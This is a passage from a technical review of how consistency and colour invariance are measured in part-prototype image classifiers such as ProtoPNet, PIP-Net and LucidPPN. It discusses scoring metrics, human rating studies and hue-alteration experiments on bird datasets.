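Huang and colleagues raised consistency with two changes. They let each prototype count only towards its own species, which removes much of the pressure to ignore similar parts on other birds. They also trained the deep layer so that two places in its map resemble each other only as much as the same two places do in a shallow layer, because shallow layers preserve more information about position in the image. On the ResNet34 backbone, consistency rose from 52.9% to 67.5% with the first change and to 70.6% with both. The first change brought the larger gain on four of the five backbones, which suggests that competition between similar species had been a major cause of prototypes landing on different parts.

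Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this model skips the step that makes each prototype coincide with a patch of a training image. Its prototypes land on the same part more reliably, but without that step the designers can no longer show exactly what each one is.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

In the table, the more accurate designs generally have more consistent prototypes. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern within ProtoPNet, which was more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes. Its consistency also rose during training. They attribute the pattern to the mistakes a network makes when it compares the head in a new image with the stomach in a training image.

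That is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational. Almost anything useful improves during training, so the rise over time is weak evidence. Bold markings on a species' head may make it easy to classify and also make its prototypes land consistently on the head, without either effect causing the other.

Another of their experiments suggests that the link between consistency and accuracy can be weak. They combined five copies of a network, each with a backbone pre-trained on iNaturalist, a dataset for classifying species. Five ProtoTrees reached 87.2% accuracy with 16.8% consistency, while five copies of their own model reached 88.5% accuracy with 57.0% consistency. Consistency differed by about 40 points but accuracy by only 1.3, so a classifier can be very accurate even if its prototypes rarely keep to one part.

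The accuracies warrant some caution. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test images influence training, and that none of the extensions they examined set aside separate images for tuning.

### Parts in ordinary classifiers, and the latest scores

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, obtained prototypes without training a prototype network at all. An ordinary classifier holds one list of weights, v, for each class, and scores an image by how well its activations match that list. Tan and colleagues split the list into a few prototypes that add up to it:

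v = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k.

To find them, the researchers collected the activations for images of one class and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites data as sums of a few recurring patterns. Because the patterns can add but never cancel, the method tends to produce parts when applied to images. The researchers then adjusted the patterns to add up to v exactly, which kept the classifier's predictions the same. Their pictures with three prototypes per species show one on the head, one on the belly and one on the wing.

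Across the same five backbones, these prototypes scored between 49.7% and 65.2% for consistency and between 56.9% and 82.8% for stability. Tan and colleagues present this as an advance on earlier work, based on a comparison with only the base version of Huang and colleagues' model. The full version is more consistent than the post-hoc prototypes on every backbone (70.6% against 62.3% on ResNet34, for instance) but less stable on four of the five.

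On every backbone, prototypes taken from an ordinary classifier stayed on the same part far more often than those ProtoPNet was trained to learn. Tan and colleagues report that this advantage grew when they used more prototypes. It therefore seems unlikely to come from their using three per species rather than ProtoPNet's ten, although three can settle on the most obvious parts.

Scores have not risen steadily since. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training and trains the network to match its activations to them. Each output channel belongs to one species, and the channels compete at every place in the image, so no place can strongly support several prototypes. On CUB, OPAL scored 50.5% for consistency and 75.9% for stability, second on both measures in the paper's own comparison. Its consistency is well below the 72.0% that Huang and colleagues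 reported in 2023, but its stability is higher than any figure in the 2023 table. Results from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the backbone, number of prototypes and image preparation can differ.

### PIP-Net and the purity of the top ten

PIP-Net, short for Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network, has no separate list of templates to compare with the image. It treats each channel of its last layer as a prototype, and all classes share these prototypes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version with 768. At each place in the image, PIP-Net rescales the activations so that they are positive and add up to one, which means that a prototype can gain there only if others lose. It then keeps the highest value that each prototype k reaches anywhere in the image, s_k, and computes the score for class c as

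score_c = Σ_k w_{c,k} s_k, with every weight w_{c,k} ≥ 0.

Because no weight is negative, a prototype can count in favour of a class but never against it.

PIP-Net also differs from ProtoPNet in how it learns what should count as the same. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, a review of ways to test such networks, Nauta and Seifert (2023) explain that PIP-Net is trained to give two altered versions of an image the same prototype scores. The choice of alterations therefore influences which changes the prototypes learn to tolerate. For example, including hue shifts encourages some tolerance of colour changes.

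Researchers usually score PIP-Net on CUB by purity, the share of the ten image patches most similar to a prototype that show the same labelled part. If nine of the ten contain a beak, the purity is 90%. Nauta and Seifert cite a purity of up to 93% for PIP-Net, which Nauta helped design.

PIP-Net's 93% purity is not directly comparable with ProtoPNet's consistency scores of 15.1% to 31.6%. Purity averages agreement over only the patches that a prototype matches best, with no threshold to pass. The consistency score covers every test image of the species, including those in which the best match is poor. A prototype could have 100% purity and still land on feet, leaves and tails in every image outside its top ten.

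Some evidence suggests this happens. Schlinge and colleagues report that PIP-Net's consistency on object parts is notably lower than the top-ten figure. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes users often encountering PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning, and proposes a way to split a mixed prototype into its separate concepts.

Nauta and Seifert also discuss inverse purity, a complementary measure that other researchers introduced for time series. Purity is high if every patch in a prototype's group shows a beak, for example, while inverse purity is high if the group includes every beak. Inverse purity would be more useful for studying invariance, because a prototype that responds to yellow beaks but misses black ones can have perfect purity and would still have low inverse purity.

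### Problems with the threshold, the box and the labels

Carmichael and colleagues used the consistency and stability scores to evaluate their own network, PixPNet, but objected to several features of the scores, including the 0.8 threshold, which they call arbitrary. They argue for using the plain average of the shares, which they call a soft score. Most of their soft scores lay between 0.6 and 0.8. In a typical network in that range, prototypes land on their most frequent part in well over half the images on average, even if many prototypes fall below the threshold. Prototypes do move between parts, but a low consistency score can exaggerate how much.

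They also object to the size of the box, which is the same for every network and every image. Carmichael and colleagues shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels, so a 72-pixel box covers about a tenth of the picture. The box may hold only the beak and an eye of a large bird, but the head, breast and wing of a small or distant one, where a prototype could move across half the body and still count as consistent. ProtoPNet and several of its successors crop each photograph closely around the bird, but Carmichael and colleagues do not, so the same box tends to cover more of the bird in their tests.

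A more basic problem with the box is that the area inside it may not be what the prototype responds to. Each number in an activation map depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues calculate that in most of the networks used for part prototypes, the average receptive field is the whole image. A peak at the head may therefore depend partly on the feet or the background. PixPNet limits the receptive field and uses it to work out which pixels an activation depends on, instead of stretching the map to fit the image.

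That choice alone can change the score a great deal. Carmichael and colleagues tried both ways of locating a prototype on ten trained networks. For one network with a VGG16 backbone, consistency was 44.1% with the stretched map and 69.5% with the receptive-field method. For one with a ResNet18 backbone, it rose from 25.2% to 59.2%. The receptive-field method gave a higher score for eight networks, the same score for one, and a lower score for one with a ResNet50 backbone (47.9%, down from 53.5%). Both methods were applied to the same prototypes, so when a prototype seems to land on different parts, some of that variation may be error in reading its location off the map.

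CUB's part labels cover only the bird, but prototypes also learn backgrounds and other objects that help to identify a species, such as the sea, branches and human hands. A prototype that responds to the branch under a perching bird may have a leg in its box most of the time and be scored as a consistent leg detector. Nauta and Seifert also note that a prototype may have a clear meaning that isn't a part, such as a certain colour or texture. A prototype for barred plumage would appear on the wing, tail or breast, depending on the photograph, and would be scored as inconsistent even if it found barring every time.

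The labels also distinguish left from right. Suppose a prototype always lands on the eye, and half of the photographs show the bird's left side and half its right. Neither eye appears in more than half of the boxes, so the prototype fails unless another part, such as the forehead, is in enough of them. Carmichael and colleagues merge the left and right labels, arguing that a left and a right eye are the same kind of thing and that networks often train on mirrored images.

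Hidden parts cause a similar problem. If leaves cover the belly in 6 of 30 photographs, and the prototype finds it in 23 of the 24 where it is visible, the original calculation gives 23/30, or 77%, and the prototype fails. Carmichael and colleagues count only the photographs where the part is visible. This gives 23/24, or 96%, which seems fairer.

These corrections improve the measure but make the published numbers harder to compare. Carmichael and colleagues compare PixPNet's results, calculated with merged sides and an allowance for hidden parts, with results for other networks copied from Huang and colleagues. Both corrections can only help a prototype pass, so PixPNet's 69.5% and ProtoPNet's 24.9% in that comparison are not on the same scale, though both are called "consistency". Some researchers avoid the labels and judge sameness by another network's features.

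### Pose varies within a species, colour much less

Birds of one species vary widely in pose but little in colour, so averaging a prototype's results over their photographs tests it on pose far more than on colour. If a prototype lands on the head in 28 of 30 photographs of yellow-billed cuckoos, that is reasonable evidence that it can find this kind of head in many poses.

The consistency score, like the stability score, ignores how strong the activation is, so it is not evidence that the activation stays the same across those poses. A head seen from behind can count as a success even if the prototype responds so weakly that it hardly affects the classifier's decision.

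The score provides hardly any evidence about colour. Species whose males and females differ in colour are a partial exception, but even there a prototype can fail on one sex and still meet the threshold. If 24 of 30 test images show brightly coloured males and 6 show dull females, a prototype that lands on the head of every male and no female scores exactly 0.8 and counts as consistent.

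## Scoring consistency without part labels

Few datasets have part labels, and those labels miss many concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, who built autoencoder units into the classifier FaCT, compared some of its concepts with PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined parts. One unit responded to ships' masts, which the annotators had not outlined, and another to the blaze marking on a dog's face, which matched none of the outlines.

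Without part labels, researchers need another way to judge whether two image regions show the same thing. Some use a second vision network, some use a language model that accepts images, and some ask people. None of these methods has a fixed rule for whether a red head and a blue head count as the same thing, so a high score can mean quite different things for colour invariance.

### How the C²-score works

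Parchami-Araghi and colleagues proposed the C²-score, which uses DINOv2, a vision model trained on photographs without labels, to score consistency. DINOv2 produces a list of numbers, called features, for each place in an image, and places that show similar things tend to get similar features. Other researchers have used this similarity to match points between photographs, such as the ears of two dogs.

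The calculation starts with one concept and one image. An attribution map gives each pixel's share of the concept's activation. In FaCT these shares are exact, because its designers chose layers in which the contributions of all the pixels add up to the activation. The shares A_I(p) for image I sum to 1, and the score uses them to take a weighted average of DINOv2's features H_I(p) over the pixels p:

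E(I) = Σ_p A_I(p) H_I(p).

If 90% of the activation comes from a wheel on the bus, E(I) is mostly DINOv2's representation of that wheel.

DINOv2 works on a coarse grid, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used another network, LoftUp, to produce features for every pixel. As a result, the features at a point on a broom were somewhat similar to those at places in photographs that had nothing to do with brooms. Subtracting the dataset's average feature largely removed this unwanted similarity.

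The next step compares the averages from different images by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Images that activate the concept strongly count for more. If S_I is image I's share of the concept's total activation, then

consistency = Σ_{I≠J} S_I S_J cos(E(I), E(J)).

The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a random concept, whose attribution map is random on every image.

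Subtracting the random concept's consistency matters because some methods learn separate concepts for each class. The images for such a concept might all show school buses, and any two regions of school buses are fairly similar. The random concept's consistency was 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but averaged 0.40 within single classes, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between classes. A concept with a consistency of 0.6 would therefore drop to about 0.2 after subtraction if it belonged to one class, but would stay near 0.6 if many classes shared it.

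### Missing pairs and unequal samples

Suppose two images activate the concept equally, so that each has a weight of 0.5, and their regions have a cosine similarity of 0.7. The sum counts the pair twice, once in each order, and each count adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175, so the consistency is 0.35 before subtraction. Even if DINOv2 represented the two regions identically, this figure would be only 0.5, because the formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself and the weight of that comparison.

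In general, the maximum is 1 − Σ S_I². For equally active images, that is 0.8 with five images, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. It is lower if a few images dominate. If one of ten images supplies half the total activation and the other nine share the rest equally, the maximum is 0.72. Dividing by the maximum would correct for this, but the paper's appendix doesn't describe doing so. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do discard concepts that activate on fewer than five images, and the effect is tiny for a concept with many images.

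The choice of images may matter more. For each concept, the researchers used the top 5% of the test images that activated it, with a minimum of ten. A channel that is active on 40,000 of the 50,000 test images is therefore judged on 2,000 images, while an autoencoder unit that is active on 400 is judged on only 20. The channel has to stay consistent much further down its ranking, which could explain some of the sparse units' advantage on this score.

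### The results, and 38 people's ratings

In the last block of a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, the average C²-score was 0.09 for the network's ordinary channels and 0.37 for FaCT's units. In the third of four blocks of DenseNet-121, another CNN, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39. On ImageNet, FaCT was at most three points less accurate than the same network without the autoencoder. On CUB, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.58 in the last block of a ResNet-34, and accuracy fell by less than a point.

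Parchami-Araghi and colleagues recruited 38 volunteers to test whether people also saw more consistency in FaCT's units. They drew 100 units at random from an early layer of the DenseNet and 100 from a late layer, with 30 ordinary channels from each layer for comparison. Each participant saw 46 sets of ten top images and rated how "interpretable and consistent" each set was, from 1 to 5. The instructions said a concept could be a colour, a pattern or something more complex, such as eyes or windows. In both layers, participants rated FaCT's units far higher than the channels.

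The researchers then compared each participant's ranking of the late-layer concepts with the ranking by consistency score. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. This is good evidence that, for late layers, the score tracks whether people see something in common in a set of pictures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for early layers, where more of the concepts are colours and simple patterns. They also didn't ask what the pictures had in common, so a participant could give a 5 to ten red heads or to ten heads of various colours.

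The study also tested whether attribution maps help. Every unit appeared in two versions, one with maps under the images and one without, and no participant saw both. The maps raised ratings of early-layer units by about half a point on average. One unit that responded to backgrounds gained 3 points, and one that responded to upward curves gained 2.5. These two gains are uncertain because only about four people rated each version. The paper also plots the effect only for concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps, and concepts picked for their low ratings would tend to score higher with a second group of raters even without maps. Still, people can see what ten seemingly unrelated photographs share once they know where to look, so the top images alone may make a concept seem less consistent than it is.

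### DINOv2's standard of sameness

The C²-score depends on which things have similar features in DINOv2. Suppose, for illustration, that the cosine similarity is 0.8 between two bird heads of the same colour and 0.5 between heads of different colours. Over many images, a concept that responds only to red heads would score about 0.8. A colour-invariant concept that responds equally to red and blue heads, with as many images of each, would score lower, at about 0.65, because half of its pairs differ in colour.

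If DINOv2's features did not depend on colour, every pair of heads would have a similarity of 0.8, and both concepts would score the same. The colour-invariant concept could score higher only if DINOv2's features were more similar for heads of different colours than for heads of the same colour, which seems unlikely. A high C²-score is therefore no evidence of colour invariance. The examples that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show include units for red surfaces, bright yellow, white shirts and the brown fur of Saint Bernards. Such units can be perfectly consistent because each responds to a single colour.

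Another problem is that averaging over pixels can give a concept a score close to the maximum even if it doesn't keep to one part. If half of its activation comes from the head and half from the wing in every photograph, its average features will be much the same each time. A concept that responded to the head in half of the photographs and to the wing in the other half would score far lower, although the overall mixture of parts is the same.

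Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge two open questions: what DINOv2's limits are for different kinds of concept, and whether a better model exists for scoring consistency. Researchers could check how DINOv2 handles colour by recolouring a head in an image and measuring how much its features change. Without such a check, a low score could be due to the concept, the attribution map or DINOv2.

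### Monosemanticity scores

Researchers also score single units for monosemanticity, meaning whether a unit stands for just one thing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe related measures that calculate how similar a unit's images, or crops from them, are to one another. They say the C²-score has the advantages of using attribution maps over the full image and subtracting a random baseline.

The maps make a difference for small concepts. The top images for a wheel unit might show a school bus, a bicycle and a tractor, which have little in common as whole pictures, so a score based on whole images would be too low. Such a score could also be too high for a unit that responds to a cuckoo's bill in some photographs and its feet in others, because the top images would all show cuckoos on branches. Crops reduce both errors if they are about the right size, but FaCT's concepts range from small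 ones, such as a bicycle helmet, to wood grain that covers much of the picture.

A monosemanticity score still needs a standard of similarity, so it has the same difficulty with colour as the C²-score. The features used to compute the score determine whether a unit for red and blue heads counts as one concept or two, like the unit for airplanes and airports.

### Language models as judges

Another approach is to describe the concept in words and test the description. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) does this with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The model is given images that activate a concept, usually alongside images that do not, and writes a short label. GPT-4.1 then judges whether the label applies to each of a new set of images, with up to 100 that activate the concept and 100 that do not. The score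 measures how well these judgements match the concept's activations.

Unlike the C²-score, this method also counts the images that a concept misses. If the label is "bird's head" but the concept does not activate on blue heads, the judge will still match blue heads to the label, which lowers the score. This can happen only if the test images include blue heads. Suppose all 100 activating images show red heads and 4 of the 100 others show blue ones. A perfect judge's answers would differ from the concept's activations on 4 of the 200 images, giving an accuracy of 98%. With 50 blue heads among the others, accuracy would be 75%. The concept is equally narrow in both cases, so a researcher who draws the other images at random could easily include too few blue heads to notice the problem.

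Meissen and colleagues checked the method on computer-generated faces with known attributes. They reported an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of activating images that the judge accepts). The true attribute names scored 88.2%, and the language model's labels scored at least 85.2%. The true names scored below 100% because the directions they described didn't detect the attributes perfectly.

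Scores were lower for autoencoder units, whose meaning nobody knew in advance. The best settings gave 67.2% for the faces, 69.9% for microscope images of tissue and 71.2% for satellite photographs, while guessing would give about 50% in each case. A short label therefore predicts much, but far from all, of what such a unit does. These units summarised whole images, so the test doesn't show whether a unit responds to the part named in its label.

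The experiments also suggest that the images that activate a unit most strongly are not always the best ones for labelling it. On the synthetic faces, labels were best when the language model saw images with high activations. On the tissue and satellite images, the most extreme activations gave scores of only 63.6% and 65.0%, about six points below the best results from a wider range. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a unit for pale staining in tissue, which may respond most strongly to empty slides because they are the palest. A label based on those slides would fail to describe the staining.

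They also tried pairs of generated images meant to differ only in the concept, which is close to what an invariance test requires. For faces, these pairs raised the score to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% with random non-activating images and 62.0% with none. For tissue images, they lowered it from 68.4% to 60.5%, and for satellite images from 69.6% to 65.2%. A generator can remove the glasses from a face without changing anything else, but it's unclear what the matching image for a photograph of open water would be. Real images chosen to match closely except for the concept did worse than random images in all three datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that true matches are rare. Tests that change one property at a time will therefore usually need edited or synthetic pictures.

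GPT-4.1 often both wrote and judged the labels, so if it misreads a kind of image in the same way both times, the score will be too high. Meissen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when a different model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the labels, but GPT-4.1 was still the judge.

### Do people choose the same name?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, tested whether people agree on a name for a concept. Their classifier, BotCL, learns its own concepts from class labels and marks where it finds each one. For each CUB concept, 30 paid online workers looked at test images with these regions marked and chose phrases from a fixed list, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, workers also saw regions the researchers had marked by hand and randomly scribbled ones.

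| Regions shown (CUB) | Answers naming something consistent | Pairs of answers that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% |
| BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% |
| Random scribble | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Workers agreed about BotCL's concepts almost as often as they did about hand-marked regions. Even when researchers had deliberately marked one thing, two workers gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, which shows how little agreement to expect. The gap was wider on handwritten digits, with 20 workers per concept. Agreement there was 83.8% for hand-marked regions and 58.1% for BotCL.

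However, workers' agreement on a name depends on which names they can choose from. One BotCL concept responded to the yellow head of the yellow-headed blackbird. When Wang and colleagues switched it off and searched for the most similar images, more black-headed birds appeared among the top eight, so the concept evidently carried information about colour. If the list contained "head" but not "yellow head", workers could all choose "head", and their agreement would not show that the concept depended on yellow.

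A concept with a single name can also cover several different things. Wang and colleagues ran a separate test on artificial images made of simple shapes, where they knew the right answer. BotCL classified these images almost perfectly, even though each of its concepts usually covered several shapes. This doesn't prove that the bird concepts were mixed too, but it shows that BotCL can classify images accurately without each concept standing for one thing.

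### Rating consistency and accuracy separately

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, asked separate questions about consistency and naming. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Because CLIP can represent words and images in the same space, they could automatically name each unit with whichever of 20,000 common English words lay closest to its direction.

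The researchers picked units whose names fitted their directions closely, moderately or poorly, and took the top images for each from three photograph collections. Raters first judged whether the images shared a meaning that a person could understand and, if so, how accurate the name was. The comparison group was CLIP's own channels, which another automatic method had named.

Raters found the autoencoder units clearly more consistent than the channels. In both groups, consistency fell as the names fit the directions less well. Rao and colleagues suggest that some of the poorly fitting concepts have no meaning that people can recognise. A limited vocabulary alone wouldn't explain why people saw less in common among the images, though it could explain a bad name.

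The top images for one of their units, named "asleep", showed sleeping animals of different species. People readily see what these images have in common, although the animals differ in colour, shape and size. A score based on the similarity of image features might be much lower than a human rating of the same unit. Human raters can therefore give credit for a broad concept, as long as they recognise the category.

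### Finding the odd one out

Intruder tests use neither names nor rating scales. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) showed people five images, four of which belonged to one concept, and asked them to find the one that didn't. If the concept is clear, the intruder should stand out. Participants could answer "None", but that counted as wrong.

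Each of the study's 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about BotCL and half about the researchers' own model, LCBM. The tasks were to find intruders, choose an image to complete a set of four, and name a concept in one or two words. Participants did better with LCBM than with BotCL, by up to 25 percentage points at finding intruders and up to 64 at completing the set. They also agreed more closely on names for LCBM's concepts, as measured with a language model that compared the names' meanings.

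BotCL therefore looks much weaker here than in its own study, where it nearly matched hand-marked regions. The different tasks may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues' workers saw marked regions and chose from a list, while De Santis and colleagues asked people to answer in their own words. The largest differences are also the most flattering to report, and the two studies used different sets of images, so neither result measures the general quality of BotCL's concepts.

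A correct answer in an intruder test doesn't show which property the person used. In De Santis and colleagues' sample question, the intruder is the only bird in the set and also the only animal with a black coat, so someone sorting by species and someone sorting by colour would choose the same picture. A person could also spot an intruder from the background alone, because LCBM learned one concept for animals and objects on dark backgrounds and another for animals on light ones.

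The method could test colour invariance if researchers chose the intruders for that purpose. People have to use the part to pick out a red wing from four red heads, and the colour to pick out a blue head. But if the blue head and the four red ones all come from the concept's own top images, picking out the blue one would only show that people can see the colour difference. Whether the blue head belongs in the set depends on what the concept is supposed to be.

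### Splitting a mixed prototype

*Personalized Interpretability* lets each user decide which image patches belong to the same concept. Its method, YoursProtoP, starts with a trained PIP-Net, in which each prototype is a channel. If a user thinks a prototype mixes concepts, they sort its top patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The program copies the channel and trains the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B. It then refits the weights that connect the two channels to the classes. The rest of the network stays fixed throughout.

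PIP-Net has hundreds of channels, so a program first looks for suspicious ones. It links any two of a prototype's top patches whose features are similar enough, then looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. If a prototype has two separate groups of at least two patches each, the program flags it. The program judges similarity using the classifier's own features, so it could miss a mixture that the network represents as one thing.

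For the user study, the researchers chose the ten prototypes with the most widely separated groups in each of three datasets: CUB, one of cars, and one of cats and dogs. Each dataset had 18 participants, for a total of 54.

| Result | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent before splitting | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
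| Agreement between users on sorting patches | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between users and the program | 92% | 78% | 54% |

The first row shows that people mostly agreed with the program's choice of bad cases. It doesn't show that nine in ten PIP-Net prototypes for birds are mixed, because the program had picked out the worst ones. The second row is weaker evidence because participants were judging the result of their own sorting, and there was no comparison with a random split. Agreement on cats and dogs may have been low because, as the paper suggests, those prototypes contained more than two concepts, so different people could reasonably have divided them in different ways.

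### When variety counts as a fault

One of the inconsistent prototypes in *Personalized Interpretability* combines throat and head regions of different colours. The paper treats this as a defect because users cannot tell what the prototype means. In a test of colour invariance, a response to the same part in several colours would be a success. The patches in this example differ in both part and colour, so people may have objected to either difference.

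Suppose that a prototype responds equally to red heads and blue heads. If a user sorted the red heads into A and the blue heads into B, YoursProtoP would split this colour-invariant head detector into two, one for each colour. The user would probably rate both as more consistent than the original, even though neither would be colour-invariant.

The paper's test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, shows a similar disagreement about parts. One prototype had some patches with a red wing and a leg, and others with only a leg. For these birds, the researchers define purity as 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in the ten strongest patches. With two combinations, purity is 50%, so by this measure the prototype needs splitting. But a leg appears in every patch, so the prototype would count as a perfect leg detector under the usual purity measure, scoring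 100% for the share of patches that contain the most common part.

The same gap appears with real birds. Splitting raised the average purity of the ten flagged CUB prototypes, measured by part labels, from 84% to 90%. Even before splitting, more than eight in ten patches showed the prototype's usual part, yet participants judged such prototypes inconsistent 92% of the time. Colour might explain this, but so might a couple of stray patches, because a prototype with eight heads and two wings has a purity of 80% and still looks mixed. To find out which, researchers would have to show people patches of a single part that differ only in colour and ask whether they belong together.

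People's answers would probably depend on what they wanted from the explanation. A prototype that covers both red and blue heads shows that the network can find a head, but not which colour led it to predict one species over another.

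## Changing the colour of a part

The most direct way to test whether a head prototype depends on colour is to recolour only the head and measure how far the prototype's activation falls. Experiments approximate this by recolouring the whole photograph, removing its colour, or generating a new picture of a bird with one attribute changed.

### Measuring the drop in similarity

Nauta and colleagues altered photographs in five ways and measured how much each alteration lowered the image's similarity to a ProtoPNet prototype. They shifted every pixel's hue slightly round the colour circle. They reduced saturation by averaging the picture with its greyscale version, and contrast by averaging it with a uniform grey. They changed shapes with a wavy distortion, and texture with a filter that smooths fine detail.

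Let g(j, k) be the similarity between prototype j and image k, and ĝ(i, j, k) the similarity after alteration i. The local importance of the altered property is the drop:

φ_local(i, j, k) = g(j, k) − ĝ(i, j, k).

Both similarities are measured at the same place in the image. Otherwise, the prototype might match the head in the original and the wing in the altered copy, and the drop in similarity would reflect two different parts. But ProtoPNet computes its class score from the best match anywhere in the image, so that score may fall by less than the local importance suggests.

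The global importance summarises the drops for one prototype over all the training images:

φ_global(i, j) = Σ_k φ_local(i, j, k) g(j, k) / Σ_k g(j, k).

The average gives more weight to images that match the prototype well. A photograph with no visible beak has a low similarity to a beak prototype, and recolouring the photograph hardly lowers that similarity. An unweighted average would count this small drop as evidence that colour is unimportant.

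For example, suppose a hue shift lowers the similarity by 0.9 in an image where the similarity was 4, and by 0.1 in an image where it was 1. The global importance of hue is then (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.74, while the plain average of the two drops is 0.5.

### What 2,000 bird prototypes responded to

Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on CUB and scored how much hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture mattered to each of its 2,000 prototypes. Saturation and contrast had small effects on most prototypes. The importance of shape and texture varied much more from one prototype to another, and that of hue varied most. The same small shift in hue barely affects some prototypes and greatly weakens others.

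People can also use the scores to correct natural misreadings of a prototype's picture. For one prototype, the global scores were highest for hue and very low for shape, although its picture shows webbed feet and a person might take it for a detector of swimming birds. The birds of other species that matched it best had red feet. Hue had little importance for another prototype, although its picture seems to show a red eye. Its best matches in other species included a black-eyed bird, and they shared dark and light stripes around the eye.

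Even prototypes that look alike can depend on different properties. The researchers found 93 pairs of same-species prototypes that were nearly but not exactly identical in the network's representation. Most pairs had similar importance scores, but a few had very different ones.

### Small shifts and matched strengths

Nauta and colleagues shifted hues by at most a tenth of the colour circle, or 36 degrees, in either direction. This can turn red into orange or blue into purple, but not red into blue. They kept the changes small because a network may behave erratically on pictures unlike those in its training. A low score for hue therefore shows that a prototype tolerates a slightly different colour, but it might still fail on a very different one.

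Shifting the hue also leaves pure black, white and grey unchanged, and it cannot turn a yellow bill black. For the white pelican, hue was important for two of the four prototypes the paper illustrates. Nauta and colleagues call the scores reasonable given the bird's white colour and long neck. But a hue shift does not change white feathers, so the orange beak is a more likely source of the drop.

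The colour shift also applies to the whole photograph. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that, in most part-prototype networks, an activation at the head can depend on pixels anywhere in the image. When a head prototype's similarity falls, the recoloured belly or background may therefore be partly responsible.

Comparing hue with shape or texture is harder still. To make the five alterations equally strong, the researchers adjusted each one until it moved the network's internal representation of the training images by the same average distance. If hue had little effect on a network's representation, they would have had to shift the hue further to reach that distance. The adjustment therefore hides some of the difference between properties the network relies on heavily and those it barely uses. Comparing two prototypes' scores for hue is safer, because both were tested with the same shift.

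One of the paper's checks also seems to contain an error. Nauta and colleagues computed the global scores separately on training and test images, and concluded from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, that the scores did not differ significantly. But they report extremely small p-values, which would normally mean that the averages did differ. Even a large p-value could not show that each prototype kept its score, because some scores could rise while others fell. A correlation between each prototype's two scores would be a better test of this.

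### Giving colour its own branch

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, built a network that separates colour from shape and texture from the start. One branch receives a greyscale version of the photograph, in which each pixel's brightness is

w = 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b,

where r, g and b are its red, green and blue values. The other branch receives a colour version shrunk to a coarse grid, and processes each cell of the grid separately. It can respond to a patch of yellow but has no access to the shape of the patch.

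Each species has one prototype for each part. One branch rates how well each place in the image matches the prototype in shape and texture, and the other rates how well it matches in colour, both from 0 to 1. The network multiplies the two ratings at each place and keeps the highest product. If a head is rated 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.9 for colour, the product is 0.81, but if its colour is rated only 0.2, the product is 0.18. The two ratings let a user see that the second head has the right shape and texture but the wrong colour, whereas a single similarity score would show only that the match was poor.

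The greyscale branch gives the same output when hue changes but brightness does not, because its input stays the same. However, colours often differ in brightness too. By the formula above, pure yellow has a brightness of 0.886, pure red 0.299 and pure blue 0.114, on a scale from 0 to 1. A yellow bill looks almost white in greyscale and a black bill stays black, so even this branch may treat them differently.

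Colour added little to accuracy on CUB. The greyscale branch alone identified the bird species in 80.4% of test images, compared with 81.8% for both branches together. Colour raised accuracy by 1.7 points on flowers (from 93.6% to 95.3%) and by 0.3 points on dog breeds. It made no difference for car models, which makes sense because manufacturers sell the same model in many colours.

Pach and colleagues then rotated the hues in the CUB test images at random and rescaled each pixel to keep its brightness the same.

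| Network | Original colours | Altered hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net lost 31 points, although the success of the greyscale branch shows that most of these birds can be identified without hue. A network can therefore depend heavily on colour even when the pictures contain enough other information. Some of PIP-Net's loss may come from unnatural pixels, since no normal pixel is both pure blue and as bright as pure yellow. The test also measured species labels, not the responses of single prototypes. If a species has a distinctive colour, a network that changes its answer when the colour changes may be using the evidence reasonably.

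In a user study, 60 online workers saw a network's evidence for its two most probable species, without the scores, and guessed which one it had chosen. Those who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net's and the 50% expected by chance. The difference between the two networks was only just significant (p = 0.044). LucidPPN's explanations also included a drawing of where each part was, so separating the colours may not account for all of the improvement.

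### Several patches for one prototype

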